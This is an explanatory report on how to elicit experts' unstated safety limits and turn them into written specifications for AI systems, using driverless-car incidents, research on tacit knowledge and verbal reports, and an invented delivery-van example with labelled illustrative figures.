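# Eliciting unstated safety limits from experts for AI specifications

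## What an unstated safety limit is and what a specification needs

Eliciting safety limits means finding out from experienced people where conduct in their field becomes unacceptably dangerous, and expressing that limit in a form an AI system can follow. Drivers, surgeons and reactor operators often stop before doing something dangerous without being able to state the rule they followed. A machine that takes over part of their work lacks these limits unless its builders supply them as text, examples or data.

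In a recent case, on November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris when a driverless Waymo robotaxi came up to the stopped line. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (2026), the car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the car settled back into the stopped lane. Five days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, but the Associated Press, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), reports that it did so mainly because Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, three of them on November 5.

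A trained driver would have known to stay put, because the state teaches it. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* describes "traffic breaks", in which an officer turns on the emergency lights and weaves slowly across the lanes. Drivers must slow to the officer's speed and not pass the patrol vehicle. The limit had therefore been stated, at least for human drivers, but they still have to recognize when it applies. On Interstate 280, the traffic had already stopped, and there was a gap that looked wide enough for a car. A human driver understands that they should not drive through it. The Waymo car may have lacked the rule, or it may have failed to recognize that the rule applied, and those faults need different fixes.

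A *safety boundary*, or *limit*, is the line in a space of situations and actions beyond which an action counts as unacceptably dangerous. A *specification* is the set of written thresholds, rules, rubrics and example cases that developers use to train, instruct or test an AI system. *Elicitation* is a planned procedure for obtaining knowledge or judgments from people, and *tacit knowledge* is what a person uses in judging or acting but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. A specification can go wrong by allowing what is unsafe (a *wrong permission*) or by forbidding what is safe (a *wrong prohibition*). In the patrol car example, allowing the car to pass would have been a wrong permission. A rule that made the car stop abruptly for every police cruiser on the shoulder would wrongly prohibit safe driving, and would also cause some accidents.

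### Why rules for people fall short

Abeywickrama, Bennaceur, Chance and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* why traffic law is not a ready-made specification for a driverless car. Its rules are written in natural language, with many exceptions, conflicts that depend on context and guidance that needs interpretation. Their example is Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, under which drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible but "not cut in". To follow this rule, a program needs a specific distance or time gap, or enough examples to work one out. Under another rule, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. To apply it, a machine must predict what the other driver will do, and the prediction may be wrong. Human learners get the missing content from instructors, who spend much of their time on special cases,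 and examiners then test whether learners interpret the rules as everyone else does.

Medicine often has no written rules to start from. The same researchers give the example of reading scans, where nobody has explicitly codified the expertise and experts differ over the features they use for fine distinctions. Specifying only an accuracy score doesn't avoid the problem, because a diagnostic system can score well by exploiting irrelevant side variables, as the researchers note of software for detecting COVID-19 in X-ray images. Such a score gives little assurance that the system will work at another hospital.

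A usable specification therefore has to refer to things the system can sense, set a threshold or give cases that imply one, cover the exceptions, and let a tester decide whether a given action complied. Engineers can structure such a document, but they usually lack the knowledge to fill it in. Knight, Nakano and Sarkov made this argument about conventional software in *Eliciting Background Information for Safety-Critical Software Specifications* (1995). Engineers overlook facts that affect safety because they don't know the field, and the field's experts, who are not trained to build software, don't see which facts matter to it. The paper proposed collecting this background in a separate document before anyone writes requirements, and its authors did so for the digital control system of the University of Virginia's research reactor.

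### Knowing more than one can tell

Collecting background works only for what experts can put into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out an acquaintance's face among a million others without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay on later uses of the idea, points out that the slogan leaves unclear in what sense people "cannot" tell what they know. Perhaps they can put each part into words but never all of it at once, or perhaps some parts can't be put into words at all. The difference matters for elicitation because a better interview helps only in the first case. The next section turns to measuring how much experts actually leave out.

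Gilbert Ryle had made a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between *knowing that* something is so and *knowing how* to do something. A learner can know that wet brakes grip poorly and still brake badly. Ryle also argued that skill cannot consist in consulting rules. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or stupidly, so if every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, that consultation would require another before it, and so on without end. Some competence must therefore work without a consulted rule, so the rule an expert offers in an interview may be a description made up afterwards, and may differ from whatever governs the expert's braking. An engineer might still find a rule that fits the expert's conduct very well, even though the expert never used it.

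In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by the reason it stays unsaid.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or they do not realize that a listener needs to be told something, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Suppose every driver at a depot knows that children cut between the vans outside one school at ten past three, but none has mentioned it because no engineer has asked. Or suppose the drivers routinely break the company's speed rule to finish their rounds and hide this from the manager. The drivers could easily state either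 fact if someone asked the right question or promised them anonymity.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. A driver feels through the wheel and the pedal that the tires are about to lose their grip, and she eases off before she could put a number on it. Collins thinks science can in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit, though the skilled person may have no use for the result. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle, in which the radius of the turn grows with the square of the speed and shrinks as the angle of imbalance grows. People can't ride by following it, though a fast enough robot might. Likewise, a wheel-slip sensor could replace the driver's feel, and engineers would find its threshold on test tracks rather than by asking her.

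*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by living in that community. For example, local custom determines whether a pedestrian's glance from the curb means "go ahead" or "I am about to cross", and how close a passing car can come before people feel threatened. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit by building step by step on what anyone knows now, though he allows that some genius may yet explain social life. In an example that bears directly on limits, he argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but the judgment of how much deviation in the finished product is acceptable remains collective.

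The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a newcomer. According to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book, balancing on a bicycle is somatic, while riding through traffic draws on collective knowledge. When an expert is silent on some point, an elicitation team therefore cannot tell at once whether to ask again, install a sensor or go and watch.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses what people know with what a task involves. Some builders of the laser copied a short top lead from working models without anyone realizing that the lead's inductance mattered, and it is odd to call that knowledge when nobody had it. The objection seems right as philosophy, and if anything it makes the example more useful for safety work. An established practice may contain protective features that no practitioner knows about. Even skilled interviews will not reveal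 those features, but observation or a controlled test might.

### The van: facts and values in one number

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which an automated delivery van must choose a speed on a wet residential street with cars parked along both sides. The California DMV gives a limit of 25 mph in residential districts unless a sign shows otherwise, and its handbook advises driving 5 to 10 mph slower on a wet road, which leaves 15 to 20 mph. The UK Highway Code, in *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, advises drivers to pass parked vehicles "carefully and slowly" because children may run out, but gives no specific speed.

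The difference between 15 and 20 is large. If the van takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 meters per second squared, its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. The table applies this formula to a child who steps out 8 meters ahead. The last column gives invented figures for the long-run rate at which the van would strike a pedestrian, per pass along the street.

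| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child | Strikes per pass (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.2 m | stops in time | 1 in 50 million |
| 15 mph | 7.8 m | stops in time, barely | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 mph | 12.5 m | 15 mph | 1 in 2 million |
| 25 mph | 18.1 m | 22 mph | 1 in 400,000 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but engineers could establish the real ones by measuring the braking and estimating how often children step out. These facts would not give them a limit. To set one, someone must decide how much risk is tolerable in exchange for parcels that arrive on time, and no measurement settles that. The slowest speed isn't automatically the right one either, and the California DMV also warns drivers against blocking normal traffic by going too slowly.

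An expert who answers "15" is combining a belief about how likely a strike is with a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Suppose a driving instructor believes the table and would tolerate one strike in 5 million passes. The highest of the four speeds that meets her limit is 15 mph. A fleet manager thinks every rate is ten times higher than the table shows but would tolerate one strike in 500,000, and so also answers 15. If a field study then confirms the table, the manager should move up to 20 mph, while the instructor should stay at 15. Nobody could work this out from a specification that recorded only "15 mph". Experts also have more authority on the strike rates than on how much risk is tolerable, because the people who live on the street should have a say in that too.

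A real collision shows the same split. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car near an elementary school in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. The Washington Times (2026) reported Waymo's account that the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before impact and that, by the company's own model, a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. That is a factual claim about what happens once the child is visible. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). This question includes the seconds before the child appeared, when the car was doing 17 mph past double-parked vehicles. Better braking data would help answer it, but investigators also need a standard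 for how much caution is appropriate.

### What counts as evidence, and what makes it reliable

Evidence of an expert's safety limit comes from what she says, how she judges particular cases, and what she does, and these can disagree. For example, an experienced van driver says "15 in the wet" when asked for a rule. When she judges forty video clips of wet streets, she accepts 20 mph where the sightlines are good and rejects 15 mph beside a row of tall vans, a cue she never mentioned. The tracker in her own van shows that she drives at 18 mph in the wet.

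Each source is distorted in a different way. Her rule contains only what came to mind, perhaps tidied up for the listener. The clips bring out cues she could not list, but she can't feel the road while watching them, and with no round to finish she loses nothing by being cautious. Her driving reflects both the feel of the road and the pressure to hurry. Careful drivers also seldom go right up to their limit, so a record of the speeds they chose is only indirect evidence of the speeds they would have refused to drive. Algorithms that infer limits from such records have to account for that gap.

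People call a judgment "reliable" in at least three senses, which are often confused. One is repeatability, meaning that the driver gives the same verdicts on the same forty clips a month later. Another is agreement between experts, or *inter-rater reliability*, which needs a correction for chance. If two drivers each accept 90% of the clips at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so a raw agreement of 82% may reflect only chance. The third, which psychologists usually call validity, is that the judgment predicts harm, meaning that the speeds experts reject injure more people than the speeds they accept.

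Experts' judgments can be consistent over time and agree with each other, yet fail to predict harm. Drivers who all learned from the same instructor, for example, may repeat the same mistake for years. But a driver whose verdicts on identical clips change from month to month cannot be tracking the danger closely. Checking judgments against actual harm also tests only the factual part of a limit. A collision record can show that the fleet manager's rates were wrong, but not whether one strike in 500,000 was too many to accept.

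Prediction is the sense that matters most for safety, but it is also the hardest to check because serious harm is rare. At 15 mph and the invented rate in the table, a fleet making 100,000 such passes a day would average one strike about every 100 days. It would take far longer to distinguish the strike rate at 15 mph from the rate at 14. Developers instead use near misses and hard braking, which are common enough to count, but someone then has to show that these predict injuries.

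## How much of expert judgment can be put into words

When an expert explains why she stopped, she may be remembering what she noticed or working out afterwards what a sensible person would have noticed, and she may not be able to tell which. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects experiments in which people inferred their reasons in this way while believing they were remembering them.

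In one experiment, passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some had also received a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited the useless hint.

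Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for the cause of a judgment look for a plausible one, using theories that anyone in their culture would share. If so, outsiders should identify the causes as well as the person who made the judgment. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application in which five details varied, such as the applicant's looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had swayed them. Outsiders who had never seen the application guessed each detail's influence from one-line descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated .94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' correlated .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

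Critics reanalyzed the applicant study and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning. The people in these experiments were also mostly students and passersby, with no training in what they were judging. Professionals did somewhat better. The weights that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave each indicator at least partly matched the weights researchers derived from their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since both groups had learned explicit rules and could recite them. They proposed also asking the stockbroker about his neighbor's weights, a check that an elicitation team could borrow. If a van driver's account of her own limit predicts her verdicts no better than her account of a colleague's limit does, she has probably described the rules the depot teaches.

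### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that most of these failures came from how people were asked. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Thinking aloud during a task only requires them to voice it, whereas explaining afterwards requires them to retrieve it from long-term memory. Much of it may never have been stored there, and people tend to fill the gaps by inference.

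They found three faults in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed. Often too much time passed between the judgment and the question. Many questions contained enough background for people to answer without consulting their memory. And some asked for things people could not have remembered, such as why they had acted differently from people in another group, or what they would have done under other conditions. The last fault is also a problem when eliciting safety limits. Competent drivers seldom reach the limit, so the natural question, "How fast would be too fast here?", is hypothetical, and they cannot answer it from memory.

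When people state what they are doing as they do it, their words and actions can match closely. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated their rule each time. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card in the pile their stated rule implied. But sorting cards is a slow, deliberate task with simple rules, and Ericsson and Simon expected thinking aloud to work less well for experts. With practice, a process becomes automatic and leaves only its result in short-term memory, so a novice may report steps that an expert cannot. People also tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding. A driver thinking aloud on the wet street would probably describe the easy stretches and stop talking when a ball rolled out between two vans.

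The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon accepted that what a report contains is reliable, but that it may leave things out. On either account, a driver can truthfully report that she is watching the gap between two parked vans, but she is much less able to say that the vans count for twice as much as the rain in her judgment. Thinking aloud mainly identifies the cues an expert uses, and a specification also needs the weight of each cue.

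### Professed rules and rules in use

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, drew a related distinction in *Theory in Practice* (1974). A person's *espoused theory* is how she says she would act in a situation. Her *theory-in-use* is the rule that governs her conduct, which an observer has to infer from what she does. The two may differ without her knowing.

Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were wrong about the causes of single judgments, whereas Argyris and Schön described stable habits. The van driver who says "15 in the wet" but drives at 18 mph may do so every wet day for years. Showing her the tracker record might help, but telling her to remember harder will not, because she believes she drives at 15.

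Neither the driver's theory-in-use nor her espoused theory is automatically safer. If an engineer copies her theory-in-use, the specification will include the effects of pressure to hurry as well as her skill. A specification based on her espoused theory may forbid safe driving.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems ran into these problems on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s. An expert system was a program that used hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to reach the conclusions a specialist would. MYCIN, for example, was built at Stanford to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. To get the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules and ran the program on cases. The engineer then took the program's mistakes back to the specialist, who suggested corrections, and the process was repeated.

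Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. Writing the software that applied the rules was comparatively easy, and one such program could be used for many subjects. Filling it with rules took long hours from specialists, whose time was scarce, and from engineers, who first had to learn enough of the subject to follow the specialists' answers. The specialists tended to give textbook rules first. They could see when the program got a case wrong, but they could not always name the rule that would have prevented the error. Each correction could also disrupt rules that had worked before.

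The van example shows why this takes so long. Suppose the engineer starts with "if the road is wet and cars are parked on both sides, drive at 15 mph or less". The driver objects that 20 is fine where she can see under the cars, then that it isn't fine near the school, then that the school doesn't matter in August. If ten yes-or-no cues can each change the answer, there are 1,024 combinations. Asking one driver about all of them, for one kind of street, would take about 17 hours at a minute each. Each answer is easy to put into words, but the number of answers makes the task hard. Some builders gave up on asking and had programs learn rules from classified cases instead. A later section compares this approach with experts' own rules.

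### Measuring what written criteria miss

Until recently, nobody had measured across many fields how much of people's judgment written criteria can capture. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attempted this with 317 million recorded human preferences and 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The preferences were choices that people had already made, such as whether maintainers merged a piece of code, whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. The researchers defined 42 prediction tasks from these choices.

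For each task, they compared up to three models, each of which can draw on more than the one before:

- The first uses only programs that check a text mechanically. For code, one program counts the tests that failed before the change and pass after it.
- The second adds written criteria, such as "message says what changed, why". A language model reads the text and scores it on each criterion, and a trained model combines the scores.
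- The third, the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and the choices people made about them. It can pick up any pattern in the text, whether or not anyone has named it.

The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a text people chose above one they passed over. Guessing gives .5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The *articulability gap* is the full model's AUC minus that of the model with written criteria. To compare tasks, they also computed the share of the predictable preference that the criteria recover:

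share = (AUC with criteria − .5) / (AUC of full model − .5)

For reader votes on short stories, the criteria score .665 and the full model .792, a gap of .127. Subtracting .5 from each score gives a share of .165 / .292, or 57%. The table gives one task from each field, with shares calculated from the scores Spangher and colleagues report.

| Field | Choice to predict | Programs only | With written criteria | Full model | Share recovered |
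|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Editors put the article on the homepage | .643 | .729 | .740 | 95% |
| Law and policy | Agency responds to a public comment | .711 | .791 | .832 | 88% |
| Humor | Reader votes on jokes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Mathematics | Reader votes on answers | .575 | .640 | .688 | 74% |
| Coding | Maintainers merge the code | .550 | .638 | .692 | 72% |
| Academia | Later citations of a paper | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
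| Fiction | Reader votes on stories | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |

The researchers put the share at 85% or more for coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and at 61 to 85% for humor, fiction and peer review, though some individual tasks in these fields fall outside these ranges. Contrary to their expectation, humor was not among the hardest to put into words. Choices by editors and juries were the easiest to capture in criteria, and crowd votes were the hardest. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgment (a correlation of .46 across the 28 tasks for which they had a full model). This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge but doesn't prove it.

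A gap of this kind could also arise because the researchers missed some criteria. To find as many as possible, they ran four search methods and drew on a bank of 53,413 criteria from rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They then estimated how much the missing criteria would add to the score, using a technique ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If the last round of searching raised the score by *G*, and a fraction *μ* of its proposals were new, the missing criteria should add at most about *G* × *μ*/(1 − *μ*). With a gain of .006 and 40% new proposals, for example, the bound is .004. On the story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from .607 to .665, and the curve levels off at .668. On several other tasks, including citations, the bound exceeded .05, so more searching could still narrow those gaps.

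The bound assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. That may be reasonable for short stories, but it is dangerous for safety limits, where the most important criterion may apply on one day in a thousand. The gains from searching through ordinary deliveries could level off without anyone mentioning the school.

Weak judges are another possible explanation, since a language model might misapply a good criterion. Better prompts added at most .05 to the score, and the researchers estimated that an ideal judge would change it by at most .031. Changes this small could not close the largest gaps, but could account for some of the small ones.

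The most serious worry is that the full model might be relying on spurious cues, such as the hour at which someone posted a joke or an answer's position on the page. The researchers removed such cues from the data where they could and corrected the scores for the rest. Under their strictest correction, the full model beat the written criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks, and in one of those by just .005. They regard the other ten as uninformative, because the correction also removes real quality that goes with a cue, as when longer stories are also better. Their reasoning is fair, but it leaves the gap well supported for story votes and citations and less certain elsewhere.

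Spangher and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer selects responses by the written criteria alone. They pooled human responses to real prompts with responses written by language models, then ranked the pool with both the criteria model and the full model. The full model's top-ranked response landed on average at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. So selecting by the written criteria loses more of the unwritten preferences than selecting by the full model loses of the written ones. This gives reason to expect a similar loss in training but doesn't demonstrate it, because the researchers didn't train a model against either ranking and nobody rated the generated texts.

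### From preferences to safety limits

The study measures preferences in creative and professional work, where a wrong verdict means that a good story goes unread, and not safety limits. An AUC also averages over all pairs of texts, whereas a safety limit depends on the few cases near that limit. Criteria that recovered 95% of drivers' preferences could still permit a fatal maneuver. The data are also all text, so they contain no equivalent of feeling the tires lose their grip.

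Content moderation is the closest example in the data to a limit, because a moderator decides whether a post has crossed a line. For four Reddit communities taken together, the written criteria scored .606 against .889 for the full model, a share of 27%. But the criteria scored .837 when the researchers fitted them to just one of the four, a forum about books. Much of what seemed impossible to put into words was apparently a difference between communities that a single set of criteria had obscured. Limits for delivery vans may similarly vary by kind of street, so a team should try writing them for each kind before concluding that drivers can't explain them.

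The method carries over better than the percentages. A team with enough expert verdicts on recorded driving could train one model on the verdicts and another on scores for the written criteria, then compare the two on new clips. If the first reached .90 and the second .80, the criteria would capture 75% of what is predictable. Forty clips would be far too few, and the team would still have to find out what the other 25% is. A model trained on verdicts learns the experts' prejudices as well as their skill. In the peer-review data, for instance, the researchers had to correct for unidiomatic English, among other cues.

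### Unsayable, or not yet asked for

The view that some expertise cannot be put into words, even in principle, has credible supporters. Spangher and colleagues cite Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, who argued in 1985 that a programmer's understanding of a program "could not, in principle, be expressed in terms of rules". He thought this understanding depends on seeing that a new situation resembles an old one, and that no list of criteria captures such resemblances. He described a capable, motivated team that took over a program with full documentation and still missed things that the original team spotted instantly. Written rules also need interpreting. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the study, had earlier found that food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding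 rules did not.

The best evidence that more of expert judgment can be put into words comes from telling the sex of day-old chicks by eye, which was a standard example of a skill that nobody could explain. Trainees learned it by sexing live birds while experts checked them, and none of the sexers whom Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked in 1987 recalled seeing a simple diagram. The two psychologists then taught beginners a single cue, the shape of one contour, in about a minute, and the beginners' accuracy on 18 difficult photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%. The skill had seemed impossible to explain partly because nobody had drawn a simple diagram of the cue.

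Spangher and colleagues can't settle how much of expert judgment can be put into words, because no expert wrote criteria for their study. They showed that a large automated search left out something that a practitioner with a good interviewer might have supplied. They also point out that whether a judgment can be put into words depends on the reader. A criterion such as "likely to be shared" is useful only to a judge who already knows what people share. A specification for an AI system can therefore leave more unsaid than one for a 1980s expert system could, provided its writers check that the AI fills in the rest as the experts would.

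The two sides make different predictions about safety limits. If experts could state their knowledge but haven't been asked for it, each round of better interviews should bring the written criteria closer to the directly trained model, and newcomers who are given the text should judge unfamiliar clips almost as the experts do. If experts can't put some of it into words, the criteria should stop improving before they match the model, however skilled the interviewer, and newcomers should improve by working alongside experts but not by reading more. On Collins's view, the gap should be largest for collective knowledge, such as how to read a pedestrian's glance, and a text that did capture this knowledge would go out of date as local customs changed.

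If newcomers match the experts by following a written limit, the test proves that this limit can be put into words. A failure doesn't prove the opposite, because a better question might have drawn the limit out, or the experts' verdicts might have contained errors that no sensible criterion would reproduce. Chick sexing would have counted as impossible to put into words until somebody drew the contour that separates males from females. Developers can't wait for the question to be settled. Until someone finds the words for a limit, it has to come from examples, from observed behavior or from a person who can still stop the system.

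## Interviews and cases that bring out unstated limits

An expert who cannot state a limit can often describe the last time she came close to it. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview and observation methods that use such descriptions to reconstruct the cues, goals and decisions behind skilled work. Interviewers usually take the expert back through one job, decision by decision, and ask what she noticed and what would have changed her mind, rather than asking her for a rule.

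### How much the interviews recover

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior resident and tried to describe every step and decision aloud. An investigator then asked the surgeons probing questions about the procedure and compiled their answers into a checklist. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 43%, 38% and 25% of the decisions on the checklist, although their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. One decision on the checklist, how much the surgeon can push without causing harm, is a safety limit.

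Because the checklist came from the same three surgeons, it could not include anything that all of them left out even when probed. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a better study design for cricothyrotomy, an emergency airway opened through the front of the neck. Interviews with three more surgeons contributed to its reference list. The experts who taught the procedure omitted an average of 73% of the decision steps. In their own interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 total steps unprompted and 31 after probing, which still left 15 missing. These figures are rough because the study had only three teaching experts and five decision steps, but they are a good reason to interview several people about the same task.

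Instruction based on the recovered material seems to help learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that found a large benefit, about 0.87 standard deviations. Interviews are not always the best source, though. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) found that novice math tutors did better with guidance a language model derived from experts' recorded replies than with guidance from interviews.

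### From "I just slow down" to a conditional limit

A team should choose people who do the work now, because trainers and managers may remember the rules better than the exceptions. The experts should also know different conditions, such as night rounds, school routes and steep streets. Developers of surgical assessment tools typically interview more than 15 experts and take three to six months, according to the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours with three surgeons on one procedure.

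Interviewers should read the official procedures before meeting an expert, so they can tell when the expert is reciting them. Clewley, Dodd and colleagues put this step first in their protocol for interviewing bomb disposal experts, which they had not yet tested when they wrote *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design*.

The team then collects incidents, including near misses. But if everyone respects a limit, there may be no incident to recall, so the team should also ask about ordinary work. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* used scenarios of complex but normal situations in anesthesia, rather than a crisis, to prompt experts' reflections.

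The interviewer examines each incident using the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while interviewing fire commanders. The expert first tells the whole story. She and the interviewer then make a timeline and mark the points where she could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what she saw, what she expected and what else she considered, and finishes with "what if" questions. These interviews are hard to do well, and Global Cognition, a research organization, notes that two interviewers often work together.

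Suppose an interviewer asks the van driver how she handles a wet street with cars parked on both sides, and she says, "I just slow down." He asks about the last time she slowed more than usual. She remembers turning into the street at 18 mph, passing some low cars, and taking her foot off the pedal as she came up to a tall parked van. A second or two later, a boy on a scooter rolled out from behind the van, and she stopped with room to spare. Because she had eased off before the boy was visible, the interviewer asks what she had noticed, and she says that she could no longer see the sidewalk.

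He now turns the incident into *contrasting cases*, changing one feature at a time until her verdict flips.

| Case | Her verdict |
|---|---|
| The November street at 15 mph: wet road, tall blue van | Too fast |
| The same, but on a dry road | Too fast |
| The same, but the van is white | Too fast |
| The same, but with a low car instead of the van | Acceptable |
| The same, but at 12 mph | Acceptable |
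| The same, but at 13 mph | Too fast |
| At 12 mph, but outside the school at ten past three | Too fast |

The expert had always described her limit as "15 in the wet", but her verdict stays the same when the interviewer dries the road and changes when he removes the tall van. He also changes the van's color as a decoy. If that had changed her verdict, he would have suspected her of guessing what he wanted to hear. He should also approach the threshold from both directions, since people tend to repeat the answer they have just given. If her verdict changes at 13 mph as the speed rises and at 15 as it falls, he should record both.

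Engineers can check her threshold against stopping distances. With the braking figures used earlier, a van needs 5.6 meters to stop from 12 mph and 6.3 meters from 13 mph. Her verdicts would fit a street where a child steps into view about 6 meters ahead, which engineers can measure.

More cases show that she accepts up to 20 mph past low cars and 10 mph outside the school. The interviewer writes:

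*On a wet street with vehicles parked on both sides, drive at no more than 20 mph where the sidewalk behind them is visible, and at no more than 12 mph past any vehicle that hides it. Exception: no more than 10 mph outside the school when children are leaving.*

Beside the limit, the interviewer notes the incident it came from and how the van could sense the cue, for example by measuring how much of the sidewalk its cameras can see. He should then show the driver which other cases the rule would allow. *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface that gives this feedback almost instantly. In the study, crowdworkers decided when an educational program could safely take a given action. Those who wrote rules let through a smaller share of unsafe actions than those who judged situations one by one, and the work cost much less. The workers were not experts, but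 seeing what a rule permits may also help an expert notice what is wrong with it.

Next, the interviewer asks a second driver for a case in which the draft rule would permit something he would refuse to do, and for one in which it would forbid something he does safely every day. For the first, he describes an ice cream truck. The sidewalk is in full view, so the rule allows 20 mph, but children run to the truck from across the street. For the second, he describes a row of tall vans against a factory wall, where there is no sidewalk for anyone to step off. The first driver agrees with him on both, and two conditions are added to the limit.

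Changing one feature of the starting case at a time can still miss the effects of combined changes. At dusk, for example, a low car may hide a child as effectively as a tall van. Ten features allow ten single changes but 45 pairs of changes. Panels that rate many cases can cover more of these combinations.

### Unclear answers as leads

A misunderstanding can reveal something that neither person would have thought to raise. For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi arranged 34 interviews in which one analyst asked people about software they wanted. They then examined 232 remarks that the analyst had found unclear or had misread. When the customer was an expert in another field, 84% of these remarks led to knowledge the customer had not shared. Another 12% led to something that neither person had considered.

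For example, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. The analyst asked whether the archives kept their pictures as JPG or TIFF files. After checking whether this mattered, the historian replied that there was no digital archive. The analyst had assumed the pictures were digital, and he learned otherwise only because he asked about their file format.

The researchers present their figures as illustrations, not as a validation. They classified the remarks themselves and could count only misunderstandings that somebody eventually noticed. Unnoticed misunderstandings are the dangerous ones, because the wrong meaning goes into the specification. For example, the driver may say "clear" to mean that nobody can step out, while the engineer understands that the lane is empty. Interviewers should therefore ask about vague words even when they think they understand them.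 When the driver says that she slows down "if it looks busy", they can ask her for an example of a street that looked busy and one that didn't.

### When to stop

Interviewers often stop at *saturation*, the point at which new interviews no longer add anything. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, puts a number on this. Suppose that the interviews have produced 60 mentions of limits, and that 9 limits came up only once. The estimated chance that the next mention will be of a new limit is

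9 / 60 = 15%

This is because a mention would have been new to someone who had heard the other 59 only if its limit came up exactly once, which is true of 9 of the 60 mentions. At 15%, the team should keep interviewing. If, after another 60 mentions, only 4 limits have come up exactly once, the estimate falls to 4/120, or about 3%. A team might decide to stop once the estimate is below 5% and the last three experts, chosen for their different experience, have added nothing serious.

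The estimate assumes that mentions are independent draws from a fixed pool. Interviews easily break this assumption. A driver worried about the school may bring it up five times, which makes the list look more complete than it is, so the team should count each limit once per expert. If every driver works days, a low estimate doesn't rule out missing limits for night driving. The team also needs a consistent way to decide whether "tall van" and "high hedge" are one limit or two, because this changes how many limits came up only once.

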